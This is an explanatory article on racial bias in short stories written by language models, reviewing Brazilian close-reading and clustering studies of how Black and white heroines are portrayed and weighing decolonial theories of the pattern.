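# Racial bias in fiction written by language models: how Black and white women are portrayed

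## What is being studied, and the ideas needed to follow it

Racial bias in fiction written by language models is a systematic difference between the stories they write about characters of different races. A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Pupils, parents and professional writers now use these programs to write short stories. Where researchers have compared stories about Black and white women, the stories differ in their plots and in where the heroine's good qualities come from. The difference is rarely a matter of insult, as heroines of both races are admirable and the prose is fluent.

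*Yet another algorithmic bias* (2025), a Brazilian study by Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, is a close reading of 82 stories written by language models. In one, produced in May 2024 by the Brazilian model Sabiá-2, everyone knows a Black woman named Ana for a strength "inherited from her ancestors who had faced slavery". In another, produced the same month by Llama 3, from the American company Meta, a white woman named Emily gives up office work, studies fine arts, sells her paintings in a local gallery and begins to feel "like a complete person". The prompts (the instructions given to the models) for these two stories differed by a single word. For a second Brazilian study, *Clustering Discourses* (2025), Bonil, Gondim and colleagues used a computer to sort 2,100 more stories.

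Ana and Emily only illustrate the contrast, because two different models wrote them. Some women do draw strength from their ancestors or leave offices to paint, so any problem lies in how regularly each plot goes with one race. Understanding why that regularity matters requires knowing how a model produces a story.

### How a model produces a story

Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the story ends. Early draws strongly influence the rest of the story. For example, once a grandmother appears in the first paragraph, words that fit a grandmother become more likely in the second.

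A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "She dreamed of becoming a" a model assigns 0.6 to "doctor", 0.3 to "painter" and 0.1 to "queen". At temperature 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at temperature 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Higher temperatures give more varied stories, but "doctor" remains the most likely word at any temperature. Many programs also use a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "queen" would never appear. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9, so their stories varied a good deal, but the least likely words were excluded.

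Temperature controls how random a model's output is, but raising it does not necessarily remove a bias. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open, and ran every combination of animal, setting and temperature 50 times. Across 23,800 stories, temperature had no major effect on which gender the models gave the animal.

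After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on answers that people have written or rated, which shifts the probabilities again. Ratings can remove abuse but leave flattering stereotypes in place. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) points out that in a rating guide published by OpenAI, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". A story about an indomitable heroine would not meet that description, even if it relied on a stereotype.

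### Why one story proves little

Because a language model chooses each word partly at random, the same prompt can produce many different stories. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps* about a character called Douloti. One continuation calls Douloti "he" and another "she". Both are reasonable readings of the sentence, so a bias would show only in how often each pronoun appeared and how the stories using each one differed in other ways.

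Bias in this field is therefore a property of a distribution, meaning the whole range of stories a prompt can yield and how often each sort appears. A reader cannot detect it from a single story. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 texts for each of 100 prompts from each of five models. In a later summary, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, gave the name "Juan" to a struggling student 1,380 times and to a star student once.

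Most differences are much smaller. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, five times for each combination of model, country and storyteller, and kept 62,873 stories. Words of agency, such as those about ambition and initiative, appeared 32.1 times per thousand words and punctuation-free fragments in the daughters' stories and 34.9 times in the sons'. Words of communion, meaning warmth and attachment to others, appeared 49.3 times in the daughters' stories and 46.0 times in the sons'. Over 98 per cent of the stories contained both kinds of word, whichever child they were for. A parent would not notice the difference in a single story, and its existence does not establish that it matters to a child.

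A simple measure of such a tilt is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a trait's frequency in one group's stories and its frequency in the other's. Zero means no difference, and a trait twice as common in the first group scores about 0.69. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to gender in about 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, and the same calculation works for race.

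How much the stories vary also matters. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares human stories with stories written from the same prompts by GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. GPT-3.5's stories were more positive and varied less in emotional tone. A biased collection of human stories may still contain many exceptions to the bias, but a model whose stories are more alike produces fewer of them.

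### The vocabulary of harm

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed. It differs from the discrimination lawyers and economists are used to, which denies someone a job or a loan. If every Black heroine a model produces must overcome poverty, the stories together give a narrow picture of what a Black woman's life can look like. A story can do this harm without hostile language, through the role it gives a character. For this reason, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageing in generated stories, examines who gets to resolve the central conflict.

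Cheng and colleagues define a stereotype as a trait widely associated with a group in a way that supports an existing social ranking. Under this definition, a stereotype can be flattering. Their example is a self-description that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote in the voice of a Black woman, who describes her hair as a crown handed down by "generations of strong Black women". In a story, the flattering stereotype is the heroine who meets every setback with strength and is never simply tired. Strength is a compliment to one character, but it becomes an expectation of Black women when a model repeatedly gives it to them and seldom to others.

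Essentialism goes further and treats the trait as an inherent part of the group. Ana's determination, for example, comes from her ancestry and not from anything she has done, whereas Emily's contentment follows from a decision she made.

Intersectionality is the idea that race and gender act together, so that Black women's treatment cannot be worked out from race and gender taken separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw proposed it in 1989 in a critique of antidiscrimination law, and *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) is among the studies that apply it to generated stories. If a model's stories about women were mostly about love and its stories about Black people mostly about hardship, combining the two patterns would predict love stories set in hard times. It would not predict the Black Queen, a sorceress who defends her city with storms and fires, whom Llama 3.2 produced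 for Bonil, Gondim and colleagues. But a study that compares only Black women with white women cannot show that such a character is specific to Black women. It would also need stories about men, because the same model might write Black kings with the same powers.

Markedness, when applied to people, is the difference between a group treated as the unstated default and a group whose identity is named. Linguists took the term from grammar, where English marks the plural with an *-s* and leaves the singular bare. A story that opens with "Ana, a Black woman" and goes on to "her neighbour Emily" marks Ana's race and leaves the reader to assume that Emily is white. In *We Don’t Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund report that models writing stories in Swedish and English often treated dominant identities as the default in this way.

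### Three ways to bring race into a prompt

The way race enters the prompt affects what a study can show. The most direct method is to state it, by asking for a story about "a Black woman" and then for one about "a white woman". If only that word changes and there are enough stories on each side, a consistent difference must come from that word. *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 was asked for a story about "a young Chinese girl" instead of "Rebecca", the setting moved towards exotic and culturally stereotyped themes. Names can also alter the plot. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues supplied the heroine's name in half their prompts because they had seen this happen in earlier work with names the models chose.

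A fair objection to stating race in the prompt is that a model may treat it as a request for a story about race. If so, the word "white" should have the same effect, but Emily's plot is about painting. Stating race also makes the request unusual. Few people who want a story for a white child would think to type "white", so the prompt names a race that ordinary writing leaves unstated.

A name can suggest a character's race without stating it, which is closer to how people write. Between September 2025 and February 2026, McKenna and Tshuma, who work in South Africa, gave four chatbots two story openings, each with twelve names. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other the character collects a school-leaving certificate. ChatGPT gave a character called Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, a dated plan ending in an engineering society. It gave a character with a Zulu man's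 name, Mthokozisi Sithole, a grandmother's teaching and a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big". Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave its character Nompilo Tshuma a weight in her chest and a text message from a former lover, but no career prospects. Characters called Jo-Anne Mitchell, a name with no clear racial signal, mostly had a warm home and an open future, much like characters with white-sounding names. McKenna and Tshuma tentatively conclude that the models treat a name without a clear racial signal as white.

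The pattern is suggestive, and the researchers claim no more than that. Each combination of twelve names, two openings and four chatbots produced one story, 96 in all, so any single contrast could be due to chance. Nompilo and Schalk differ in gender as well as race. Mthokozisi and Schalk are both men, but the quoted passages seem to respond to different openings, since one character is straightening his sheets and the other is about to thank his teachers. Names also carry hints of class, language and country that no one can separate from race.

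The third way is the open-ended prompt, which leaves characters' race and gender unstated so that the model supplies them. Shieh and colleagues, for example, asked for a very short story about an American doctor caring for a patient. Such prompts show who appears and who gets the subordinate role. A prompt that names a Black heroine can't show either, because it ensures that she appears and leads. However, researchers using open-ended prompts have to infer race, usually from first names, and a character called "Joy" could be of any race. When the model leaves out a group, researchers also have little text from which to judge how it portrays that group. In the animal stories of Finkley and colleagues, only 2.2 per cent of the characters were female, against 40.6 per cent male, which is strong evidence of omission but gives little basis for saying how female animals are portrayed.

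### Early work, 2019 to 2021

This line of research began with models that are now outdated. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 complete sentence openings that named a group, and took 500 completions per group for openings about jobs and another 500 for openings about reputation. One version of the model continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", but had the white man working as a police officer, a judge and president of the United States. Standard programs for rating emotional tone scored the sentence about the pimp as neutral, so Sheng and colleagues introduced "regard", a measure of how a sentence makes the group look. GPT-2 portrayed Black people less favorably than white people in both settings, women less favorably than men for jobs, and men less favorably than women for reputation. But the study measured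 race and gender separately, so Black women were not one of its groups. Lucy and Bamman studied whole stories instead of sentences. They randomly picked sentences that mention a main character from the narration of 402 contemporary books of fiction, had GPT-3 continue each one five times, and compared the results with what the human author had written next. GPT-3's stories gave feminine characters more description of their looks and more family scenes, and masculine characters more power, politics and war. The gap persisted when the same sentence had led GPT-3 to "she" in one story and "he" in another, which rules out the prompt as the cause. Giving a woman a forceful verb in the prompt did not close the gap. The human-written books showed the same tendency, and the study did not compare characters by race.

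The gender gap persists in newer models. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' study of bedtime stories, all 15 models with enough usable stories leaned towards agency over communion when the listener was a son, though Mistral 7B's lean was too small to distinguish from chance.

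## The theory: how neutral-seeming text can carry colonial ideas about women

Bonil, Gondim and colleagues hold that grammatical, neutral-looking stories can carry a colonial framing of women's bodies, meaning one that repeats the racial and gender ranking established under colonial rule and slavery. Counting can establish that Black heroines draw on their ancestors more often than white heroines do, but calling that difference colonial also depends on history. To assess this claim, we need to know what the ranking was and how a program with no opinions about anyone could repeat it.

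### Two kinds of womanhood

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used "coloniality of power" to describe a racial classification of the world's people that began with European conquest and outlasted the empires. Conquest had made some people the masters of others, and the idea of race made that outcome look natural. The classification shaped who did which work, and wages went almost exclusively to white Europeans. It also placed all peoples on one line of development, so that Europeans could see the colonised as an earlier stage of humanity and forget that they had conquered them.

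The Argentine philosopher María Lugones thought Quijano had taken gender for granted. In *Heterosexualism and the Colonial / Modern Gender System* (2007), she argues that colonial rule created different kinds of womanhood for different races. Europeans described white women of the propertied classes as fragile, sexually passive and weak in mind and body. They described colonised and enslaved women as sexually aggressive and strong enough for any labour, and regarded them as female but not feminine. The white ideal also restricted white women. In *Toward a Decolonial Feminism*, Lugones writes that the European bourgeois woman served to reproduce "race and capital" through her purity, passivity and confinement to the home.

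Descriptions of enslaved women's strength could be admiring. Lugones quotes an observer of a cotton plantation in the American South who saw "forty of the largest and strongest women I ever saw together". They carried their hoes with a "free, powerful swing", like soldiers on the march. A driver with a whip walked ahead of them, an overseer rode behind, and they worked from first light until it was too dark to see. The observer does not insult the women, and they presumably were strong, but their strength also made them seem fit for such work. A single passage cannot show how often admiration and subordination went together.

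### Controlling images and the "strong Black woman"

The American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls stereotypes of this kind controlling images, portrayals of Black women that make racism, poverty and other injustices look natural. In her account, the mammy, a loyal servant who cares for her employers' children better than her own, justified keeping Black women in domestic service. The jezebel's supposedly excessive sexual appetite excused white men's assaults on enslaved women. The matriarch, an image that a US government report spread in 1965, was supposedly too strong for her family's good. She drove men away and left her children unsupervised while she worked, which made Black poverty look like her fault rather than that of employers and landlords.

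Some controlling images are flattering, such as the mammy, whom white families loved. Collins also discusses the "Black lady", a professional who stayed in school, worked hard and achieved a great deal. Collins finds in this seemingly harmless image the mammy's endless work and the matriarch's supposed inability to keep a man. The dutiful teachers and doctors in some of the generated stories resemble the Black lady.

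The image of the "strong Black woman" has several origins. Slaveholders valued endurance in the women they forced to work, and in the matriarch image the same quality became a fault. Black communities also honoured women's endurance. In 1984 the scholar Pauline Terrelonge described a common view that Black Americans had survived mainly because of Black women's "fortitude, inner wisdom, and sheer ability to survive". Terrelonge worried that if women's strength was seen as holding the community together, many people would regard this as a woman's first duty, ahead of her own freedom.

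### Praise and rank in Brazil

The Brazilian researchers who studied Ana and Emily had a precedent in their own country in the work of Lélia Gonzalez (1935–1994). Gonzalez was a Black intellectual and activist, and the daughter of a domestic worker (Bartholomeu, 2024, *Lélia Gonzalez (author)*). She criticized "racial democracy", the belief that racial mixing had made Brazil a harmonious country without racism. *When Conviviality Hides Inequality* (Melo, 2025) explains that Gonzalez saw this belief as part of how Brazilian racism worked, because it gave people a reason not to notice discrimination. For instance, employers' job advertisements asked for "good looks", which in practice meant white applicants.

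Gonzalez's central case was Carnival. The crowd adores the *mulata*, a mixed-race samba dancer (the word is now offensive), but on ordinary days the same woman may be a *doméstica*, a maid in a white household. Gonzalez analysed interviews with women who did both jobs. One of them, Gloria Cristal, called dancing "the best profession in the world" and said that she sometimes felt like a porcelain doll. Gonzalez thought the admiration did harm, because people took it as proof that Brazil had no racial problem. She made a similar point about "positive images" in general, which portrayed Black people as naturally strong, rhythmic and sexual, and therefore suited to entertaining others, while professional work and political leadership went to white people.

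This is good evidence that praise can coexist with low rank and help to hide it. In the Carnival case, though, we can check rank separately from praise by asking who cleans whose house and for what wage. We can't do this for short stories about Ana, so anyone applying Gonzalez's argument to them has to find the ranking in the text. Gonzalez also overrules Cristal's account of her own life. Perhaps she was right to, but a theory that treats contentment as a sign of domination also needs a way to tell when domination is absent.

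### Black characters in white fiction

In *Playing in the Dark* (1992), Toni Morrison argued that white American novelists had used Black characters to work out what it meant to be white and free, since freedom is easier to see beside someone who has none. Much of her evidence concerns how sentences are built. In Ernest Hemingway's *To Have and Have Not*, a Black crewman steering a boat spots some flying fish. Where one would expect the crewman to call out, the white narrator reports that he "saw he had seen" them. Morrison thought Hemingway wrote this awkward sentence to avoid letting the man speak. The novel also contains slurs, but this sentence would place the white man above the Black man even if the slurs were removed.

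Morrison's idea that white characters are the ones with a self to discover also helps explain the white heroines, whom the colonial history explains less well. The white woman Lugones describes is passive and stays at home, whereas Emily quits her job and sells her paintings. But the characters Morrison discusses appear together in the same book. The prompts in the Brazilian studies ask for one heroine at a time, so a user who requests a single story never sees the contrast.

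### How a program can repeat a meaning nobody intended

The Brazilian researchers link history to generated text through the work of the French philosopher Michel Pêcheux, whose school of discourse analysis they follow. Its practitioners read a text closely to find which socially established meanings it repeats and what it leaves unsayable. Pêcheux held that words have no meaning by themselves but acquire it from the social position of the person using them, which also limits what that person can say. When a planter called a woman strong, he was talking about field work, but her granddaughter may use the same word to talk about what the family survived. The planter could hardly say that the woman was tired and ought to rest, because his position depended on her working.

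Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues use Pêcheux's term "discursive formation" for the rules that govern what people can say, and who can say it, in a given setting. Following the linguist Jean-Jacques Courtine, they add that such a formation contains competing voices. The word "resistance", for example, belongs to the people who fought slavery but can still become a cliché about their descendants.

Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues accept that a language model has no social position, and say that it has no intentions and interprets nothing. It recombines patterns from text by people who did have social positions, and meaning arises only when someone reads the result. "Black woman" and "strength" are just words that tend to occur together for the program, but the pairing reminds a reader who knows the history of that history. On this view, a story can carry a colonial idea even though nobody put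 it there on purpose. The effect would also depend on the reader, so a child who knows nothing of slavery may take something different from Ana's story.

Simone Hashiguti, a linguist and co-author of both Brazilian studies, uses the term "representational memory" for the fixed meanings that past discourse has attached to certain bodies. This memory lies in a society's accumulated talk and writing and doesn't depend on any individual remembering it. Grada Kilomba, a Portuguese writer and artist, uses "white fantasies" for portrayals that confine Black people to what white people imagine them to be. The American poet Audre Lorde called the standard behind such portrayals the "mythical norm": a white, thin, young, heterosexual, Christian man with secure finances. All women fall outside this norm, but Black women differ from it in race as well as gender. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues use these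 ideas to explain why the Black heroines in the stories they studied look like examples of a type and the white heroines like individuals.

### The argument step by step

The theory amounts to an argument with four claims, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Under slavery and colonial rule, people assigned certain traits and life stories to women according to race.
2. Language models repeat those assignments with high regularity.
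3. This regularity narrows who a character of each race can be.
4. So stories that contain no insult can still rank one group of women above another.

The historical claim needs documents showing that writers gave a trait to women of one race and withheld it from women of another. Lugones supplies such evidence for hard labour and sexual availability. Her evidence for magic is less direct. Colonisers called the people they ruled primitive and irrational, which could easily have led writers to the figure of the sorceress, but someone still has to show that it did. The claim is harder to support for ancestry. Slaveholders separated parents from children and sold them as property, so a heroine who knows her grandmother's stories has something that slaveholders tried to take away. A defender of the theory could reply that the colonial element is the idea that character is inherited by blood.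 That would apply to Ana, but not to every heroine with a wise grandmother.

The claim about regularity requires counts from many stories with matched prompts and more than two groups. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues point out that the same plots recur in models from different companies, which suggests that no single company's choices explain them. But models trained on much the same public text would produce similar plots for that reason, so results from several models are not independent evidence.

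"Narrowing" can refer to the stories or to their readers. Researchers can measure the range of plots and characters in a set of stories. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues also mean that fixed portrayals shape "the social imagination of who Black and white women can be". Only research on readers, rather than a close reading of the stories, could establish that.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if one set of roles is also worth more or leaves more freedom. If every Black heroine resisted oppression and every white heroine took up painting, both groups would have a narrow range and their roles would differ, but neither group would necessarily rank above the other. The Brazilian researchers do argue that the roles are unequal. In the stories they studied, white heroines can break with the past and start again, while Black heroines carry on a struggle that began before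 they were born. Bonil, Gondim and colleagues add that the "strong Black woman" crowds out Black women who are comfortable, introspective and free to choose.

This is plausible, because most people would rather have a choice than a burden. Yet a reader might admire a woman who leads her community more than one who feels restless in a secure job. To settle this, researchers could compare which characters get things that nearly everyone wants, such as safety, rest, money and help. They could also ask readers which heroine has the higher standing.

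### The same themes in Black women's writing

Resilience and ancestry are central to Black women's own fiction. In her 1984 essay "Rootedness: The Ancestor as Foundation", Toni Morrison described the guiding elder as a distinctive feature of Black writing and observed that characters' happiness often depended on having one. In Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God* (1937), a grandmother born into slavery tells her granddaughter that she never wanted to be "a work-ox and a brood-sow". The heroine of Sherley Anne Williams's *Dessa Rose* (1986) joins a slave revolt, runs away and wins her freedom. Two-line summaries of these novels would fit easily among the generated stories. Hardly anyone considers the novels colonial, which suggests that the themes are not colonial in themselves.

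The Brazilian researchers Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues say that both kinds of portrayal may match the lives of real women, and that the harm comes when these become the only ways anyone portrays them. Black women's fiction supports this view because its heroines vary so much. Gwendolyn Brooks's *Maud Martha* (1953) follows a dark-skinned wife through private hurts and angry thoughts that she decides not to act on. Cleo, in Dorothy West's *The Living Is Easy* (1948), is a snob who hurries her daughter past a playground full of poor Black newcomers from the South. The heroine of Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam* (1992) hides from the law by working as a maid. None of these characters is there to inspire her community. Fiction with this range can include many wise grandmothers without suggesting that Black women's lives contain little else.

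The reply makes the theory easier to defend but also weakens it. Exclusivity is a matter of degree, and some white heroines appear in the group of hardship stories that Bonil, Gondim and colleagues identified. Supporters therefore need to say how rare the alternatives must be before a portrayal counts as exclusive. They also can no longer call a single story colonial based on its theme alone.

The origin of the heroines is also uncertain. If models learned them largely from Black women's novels and essays, "white fantasies" is the wrong name for them, although repeating them endlessly could still do harm. The magical heroines are similarly hard to interpret. Lugones cites Paula Gunn Allen, a Native American scholar, who argued that many tribes placed female creators at the centre of the universe until colonisers replaced them with a male god. Allen was writing about North America, but the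 difficulty applies more widely. A story about a priestess who saves her city might repeat the colonial idea that colonised people are primitive, or it might recall a kind of authority that colonial rule destroyed.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

The most serious objection is that the theory may be impossible to disprove. It treats both the degraded jezebel and the exalted Carnival queen as products of the same ranking, and Collins's controlling images include both a matriarch who is too aggressive and a welfare mother who is not aggressive enough. If the results had been reversed, with white heroines learning from their grandmothers and Black heroines discovering themselves in seaside studios, a critic could have written that the models give white women a lineage and a community while cutting Black women off from their history and leaving them to cope alone. That reading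 would be about as persuasive as the actual one, and if the theory can explain both results, neither supports it.

The method does little to remove this worry. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues reject replication as a universal mark of rigour. They judge an interpretation by its plausibility and coherence, and accept that other analysts may read the same stories differently. Colleagues discussed and checked the main analyst's readings, which guards against eccentric interpretations but not against assumptions that the whole team shares. However, the stories contradicted the researchers' starting hypothesis, which was that the freedom of the short story would let models write varied plots without falling back on stereotypes. So the claim that the plots follow a racial pattern could have been proved wrong, even if the claim that the pattern is colonial is harder to test.

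Collins's work suggests a way to test the theory. She identifies a controlling image by what it justifies, so images with opposite traits can both be controlling images if each excuses an identifiable injustice. If the resilient heroine is a controlling image, stories about her should make hardship look normal or help seem unnecessary. Researchers could give such stories to one group of readers and different stories to another, then compare the groups' views. Finding no difference would count against the theory.

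Other findings would also count against the theory. Researchers could ask models for stories about an Irish or Polish woman. If those heroines also drew their strength from their ancestors, the cause might be markedness, meaning that naming any heritage leads to a story about heritage. Models might also have good reasons to avoid celebrating ancestry in stories about white women, since white supremacists often do so. The gap would then be weak evidence about how models portray Black women. Researchers could also give Black women the same one-line prompt. If their stories were as uniform as the models' stories, it would be hard to blame the models for narrowing anything.

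Bonil, Gondim and colleagues, who support the theory, say that a responsible model would write equivalent stories whatever the heroine's race, while keeping its plots and styles varied. By that standard, even if many of a model's heroines had wise grandmothers, the charge of colonial framing would fail if the model gave Black and white heroines the same range of lives at similar rates.

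## Close reading of 82 stories in Portuguese and English

*Yet another algorithmic bias*, the study that contains Ana's and Emily's stories, grew out of a concern that school pupils were taking up ChatGPT, often uncritically. Gustavo Bonil and Simone Hashiguti, who study language at the University of Campinas in Brazil, wanted to know what it would write for these pupils. They described their first tests in the Museu da Língua Portuguesa's *Dossiê Língua e Tecnologias* (2024), a volume of papers from a seminar the museum held in December 2023.

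The researchers asked ChatGPT for a news item about a robbery, and it wrote about five people robbing a bank without describing any of them. When they asked what the robbers looked like, ChatGPT declined because an answer might stereotype criminals. They then asked how the characters might look. ChatGPT gave four of them brown or tanned skin and the fifth, Mariana, light skin, and said her appearance contrasted with criminal activity. When they asked for more detail, it gave Mariana freckles and thin lips and said she was better suited to a business or social setting.

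In the 2025 paper, Bonil and colleagues describe this test differently. They recall asking for a short story, and the robbers in it are three dark or tanned men and one light-skinned woman. Both accounts include the remark about criminal activity, which is the part that matters. But the remark comes from a single conversation, and without the transcript nobody else can tell which account is right.

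The team used a single prompt for the main study, "Write a short story about a black woman" or "a white woman", in Portuguese and in English. Portuguese has several words for Black, and they chose *negra*, which has been in wide use since the eighteenth century. They typed the prompt into each service's public chat page so that the stories would be like those a pupil might get, but this meant they could neither see nor set the temperature. They discarded stories written partly in English in response to the Portuguese prompt. This left 82 stories, with 38 from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 30 from Sabiá and 14 from Llama 3. Of these, 48 were in Portuguese and 34 in English. The stories they quote date from May to December 2024.

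### Five layers of reading

The team analyzed discursive sequences, which are passages chosen because they show a meaning that recurs across the stories. The analysis had five stages, which the team calls layers. One passage that can be followed through all five comes from a Portuguese story that Sabiá-2 wrote in May 2024. A woman called Ana is walking home from work when a group of white people surrounds her, insults her and throws stones. They believe that "their racial superiority" entitles them to do this. Ana holds her head high and answers with "words of power and resistance".

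In the first layer, the analyst reads all the stories and notes recurring themes. An obvious one is the struggle against racism. In the second, the analyst extracts the passages that show these themes and interprets each one. For example, the team reads Ana's reply to her attackers as pride in being a Black woman and active resistance to oppression.

The third layer compares passages across stories, models and languages, and involves most of the interpretation. None of the passages quoted from GPT-4o's English stories resembles the stoning. One heroine, Amina, has a lump in her throat because she is afraid of disappointing her grandmother. In another story, an older woman hands the heroine some cinnamon and tells her, "Life tests us, but look at you—still standing". The team groups these with Ana's passage as examples of resilience, and classes Amina's as emotional resilience. The grouping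 is reasonable, but someone else might have put Amina's passage under family pressure, which troubles heroines of every race.

In the fourth layer, the analyst chooses a "reference" sequence to represent each theme. The paper describes each reference sequence as a synthesis of many passages, but each is a quotation. The reference sequence for resilience is Ana's passage, which also appears in the list of examples it is supposed to represent.

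The fifth layer connects the theme to history. The team uses "resonance" for the way an idea gains force as it recurs from text to text. They argue that the repeated scenes of resistance echo a racial classification that took shape in the eighteenth century and still operates. They conclude that the models portray Black women only through racism and the fight against it, "as if they could not be signified by other narratives".

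### What the Black heroines have in common

The team found three main themes in the stories about Black women: ancestry, inspiration and resilience. They report ancestry in "almost all" of them. In one by GPT-4o, Amara remembers her grandmother telling her, "Child, our roots go deep". When Amara finally speaks in public, she speaks for herself and for the generations before and after her. In a story by Sabiá-3, the heroine decides to take part in an event on behalf of "all the silenced voices".

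Inspiration means the heroine becomes an example to others. Yara, a heroine written by Sabiá-3, practises capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, in the city of Salvador, and the narrator calls her story "a testament to the countless Black women" who prepared the way for later generations. A GPT-4 heroine knows she is writing "her own story of struggle and resistance", which she will one day tell her grandchildren, and a Llama heroine thinks about how much others need role models. The team observes that being a role model is almost a duty for these women.

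Yara's ending is the team's best evidence of essentialism because the narrator states outright that Yara stands for Black women in general, so readers need no theory to see it. The title ChatGPT gave one conversation, "Black Woman Inspires Hope", is weaker evidence. The team treats it as a discursive sequence too, but the prompt had asked for a story about a Black woman, so it is unsurprising that the title mentions one. A title from a white woman's story would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

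### What the white heroines have in common

The stories about white women centre on self-discovery, new beginnings and belonging. The team describes a common plot in which a professional woman in a busy city is exhausted and lacks a purpose. She travels to a historic town, takes up art or moves closer to nature, and finds herself. In GPT-4o's stories, Eliza leaves the city for a small town by the sea, and Emma, surrounded by nature, feels that she belongs "not just to this place, but to herself".

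Sabiá-2's Clara feels grateful for a simple moment of connection with the life around her, then reflects that every person has a history and beauty of their own, "regardless of the color of their skin". This is the only quoted passage about a white woman that mentions race, and Clara's point is that race makes no difference. The word "white" in the prompt probably produced the remark. If so, the model responded to both racial labels, although race is the subject of Ana's story and only a passing thought in Clara's.

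The quoted passages give little support to the team's further claim that the white heroines' stories are more varied. Four of the five named white heroines are called Emily, Emma, Eliza and Eleanor. Eliza's final lines, about finding a new beginning by the sea, are the example of self-discovery in one table and of belonging in another, so the two themes may be hard to tell apart. A burnt-out professional who takes up painting is also a stock character. The passages show that the two groups of stories differ, but not whether one is narrower than the other.

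### Grandmothers and fresh starts

White heroines also have grandmothers, but the team argues that the past enters their stories differently. In a GPT-4o story, Eleanor leaves a library in the snow, holding a letter that reveals a love her grandmother had kept hidden, and promises to remember it. Amara, by contrast, gathers her courage "like that quilt around her shoulders" and feels her grandmother walking beside her. The team sees Eleanor's link to the past as individual and "genetic", while Amara's ties her to a community and its history.

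"Genetic" seems the wrong word, since Eleanor's connection to her grandmother is a letter. But the two grandmothers do differ. Eleanor's had a private life that her family knew nothing about, while Amara's, at least in the passages quoted, exists to give Amara strength and advice. It is hard to say whether this difference is typical, because every grandmother the paper quotes comes from GPT-4o, and the contrast could be specific to that model.

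The team's strongest claim is that white women can start again, something "rarely allowed" to Black characters, who are "trapped in the cycle of ancestry". One of their own stories complicates this. Their examples of inspiration include a sentence from GPT-4o about a woman who wants to show her younger cousins and the girls in her village that the world has room for their ambitions. In a longer extract elsewhere in the paper, this woman, Amina, left her fishing village at eighteen to chase a future in Lagos, where she worked as a tailor. Like Eliza, she left home for a new life in another place. The analyst's shorter quotation omits this departure and shows Amina only as a role model.

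A weaker contrast remains. Amina does start again, but partly for her cousins, and the story brings her back to the village. Nobody seems to be waiting for Eliza to set an example. So the heroines may differ more in whom they owe something to after they leave than in whether they can leave. The example also shows how much an interpretation depends on where the analyst begins and ends a quotation.

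### The phrase "their racial superiority"

The team argues that the stoning scene's words "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent support the false idea that white people are superior. It says a responsible model would have added a word such as "supposedly".

The grammar gives some support to the paper's reading. Most readers of the sentence "She believed that her diploma gave her the right to teach" will assume that the woman has a diploma and that only her right to teach is in question. Similarly, Sabiá-2's sentence leaves the attackers' right to throw stones in doubt but presents their superiority as fact. Pêcheux used the term "preconstructed" for content that a sentence presents as already settled, and he thought that ideology often enters a text this way.

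When a narrator reports someone's belief, however, the assumptions behind it may belong only to the believer, and readers use the context to decide. For example, readers of "He believed that the witch's curse had killed his cow" wouldn't conclude that the narrator believes in witches. Here the narrator has just called the attackers "arrogant and prejudiced" and sides with Ana throughout the scene, so the second reading is much more natural. "Supposed" would remove any doubt, but many human writers would leave it out and trust the reader, so its absence is poor evidence of bias.

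A better objection is that the scene might lead readers to conclude that the woman needs nothing from anyone else. A crowd throws stones at her and, in the passage quoted, nobody comes to help. She isn't hurt and doesn't seem frightened, as if her pride were enough to see her through the attack. That reading would make her a controlling image in Collins's sense, and the objection doesn't depend on how one interprets a single phrase.

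### Portuguese against English

The language of the prompt changed GPT-4o's stories more than Sabiá's or Llama's. When asked in English for a story about a Black woman, GPT-4o often set it in Africa, particularly in Nigeria or on the coast, and gave the heroine an African name. Its Portuguese stories rarely connected her to Africa so explicitly. Sabiá, which its developers had trained further on Portuguese text, kept to Brazilian settings in both languages, and its English stories often read like versions of its Portuguese ones. Llama sometimes answered a Portuguese prompt in English, but its plots stayed the same.

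A story about a Nigerian tailor is not in itself a stereotype, and most Black women live in Africa. The prompt didn't mention a country, so GPT-4o had to choose one. The concern would be that English-speaking Black women in the stories are seldom from Chicago or Birmingham, as though they must belong somewhere else. To establish this, the team would need to report how many stories about Black women and how many about white women were set in each place. They don't report this, and they leave the comparison of languages to later work.

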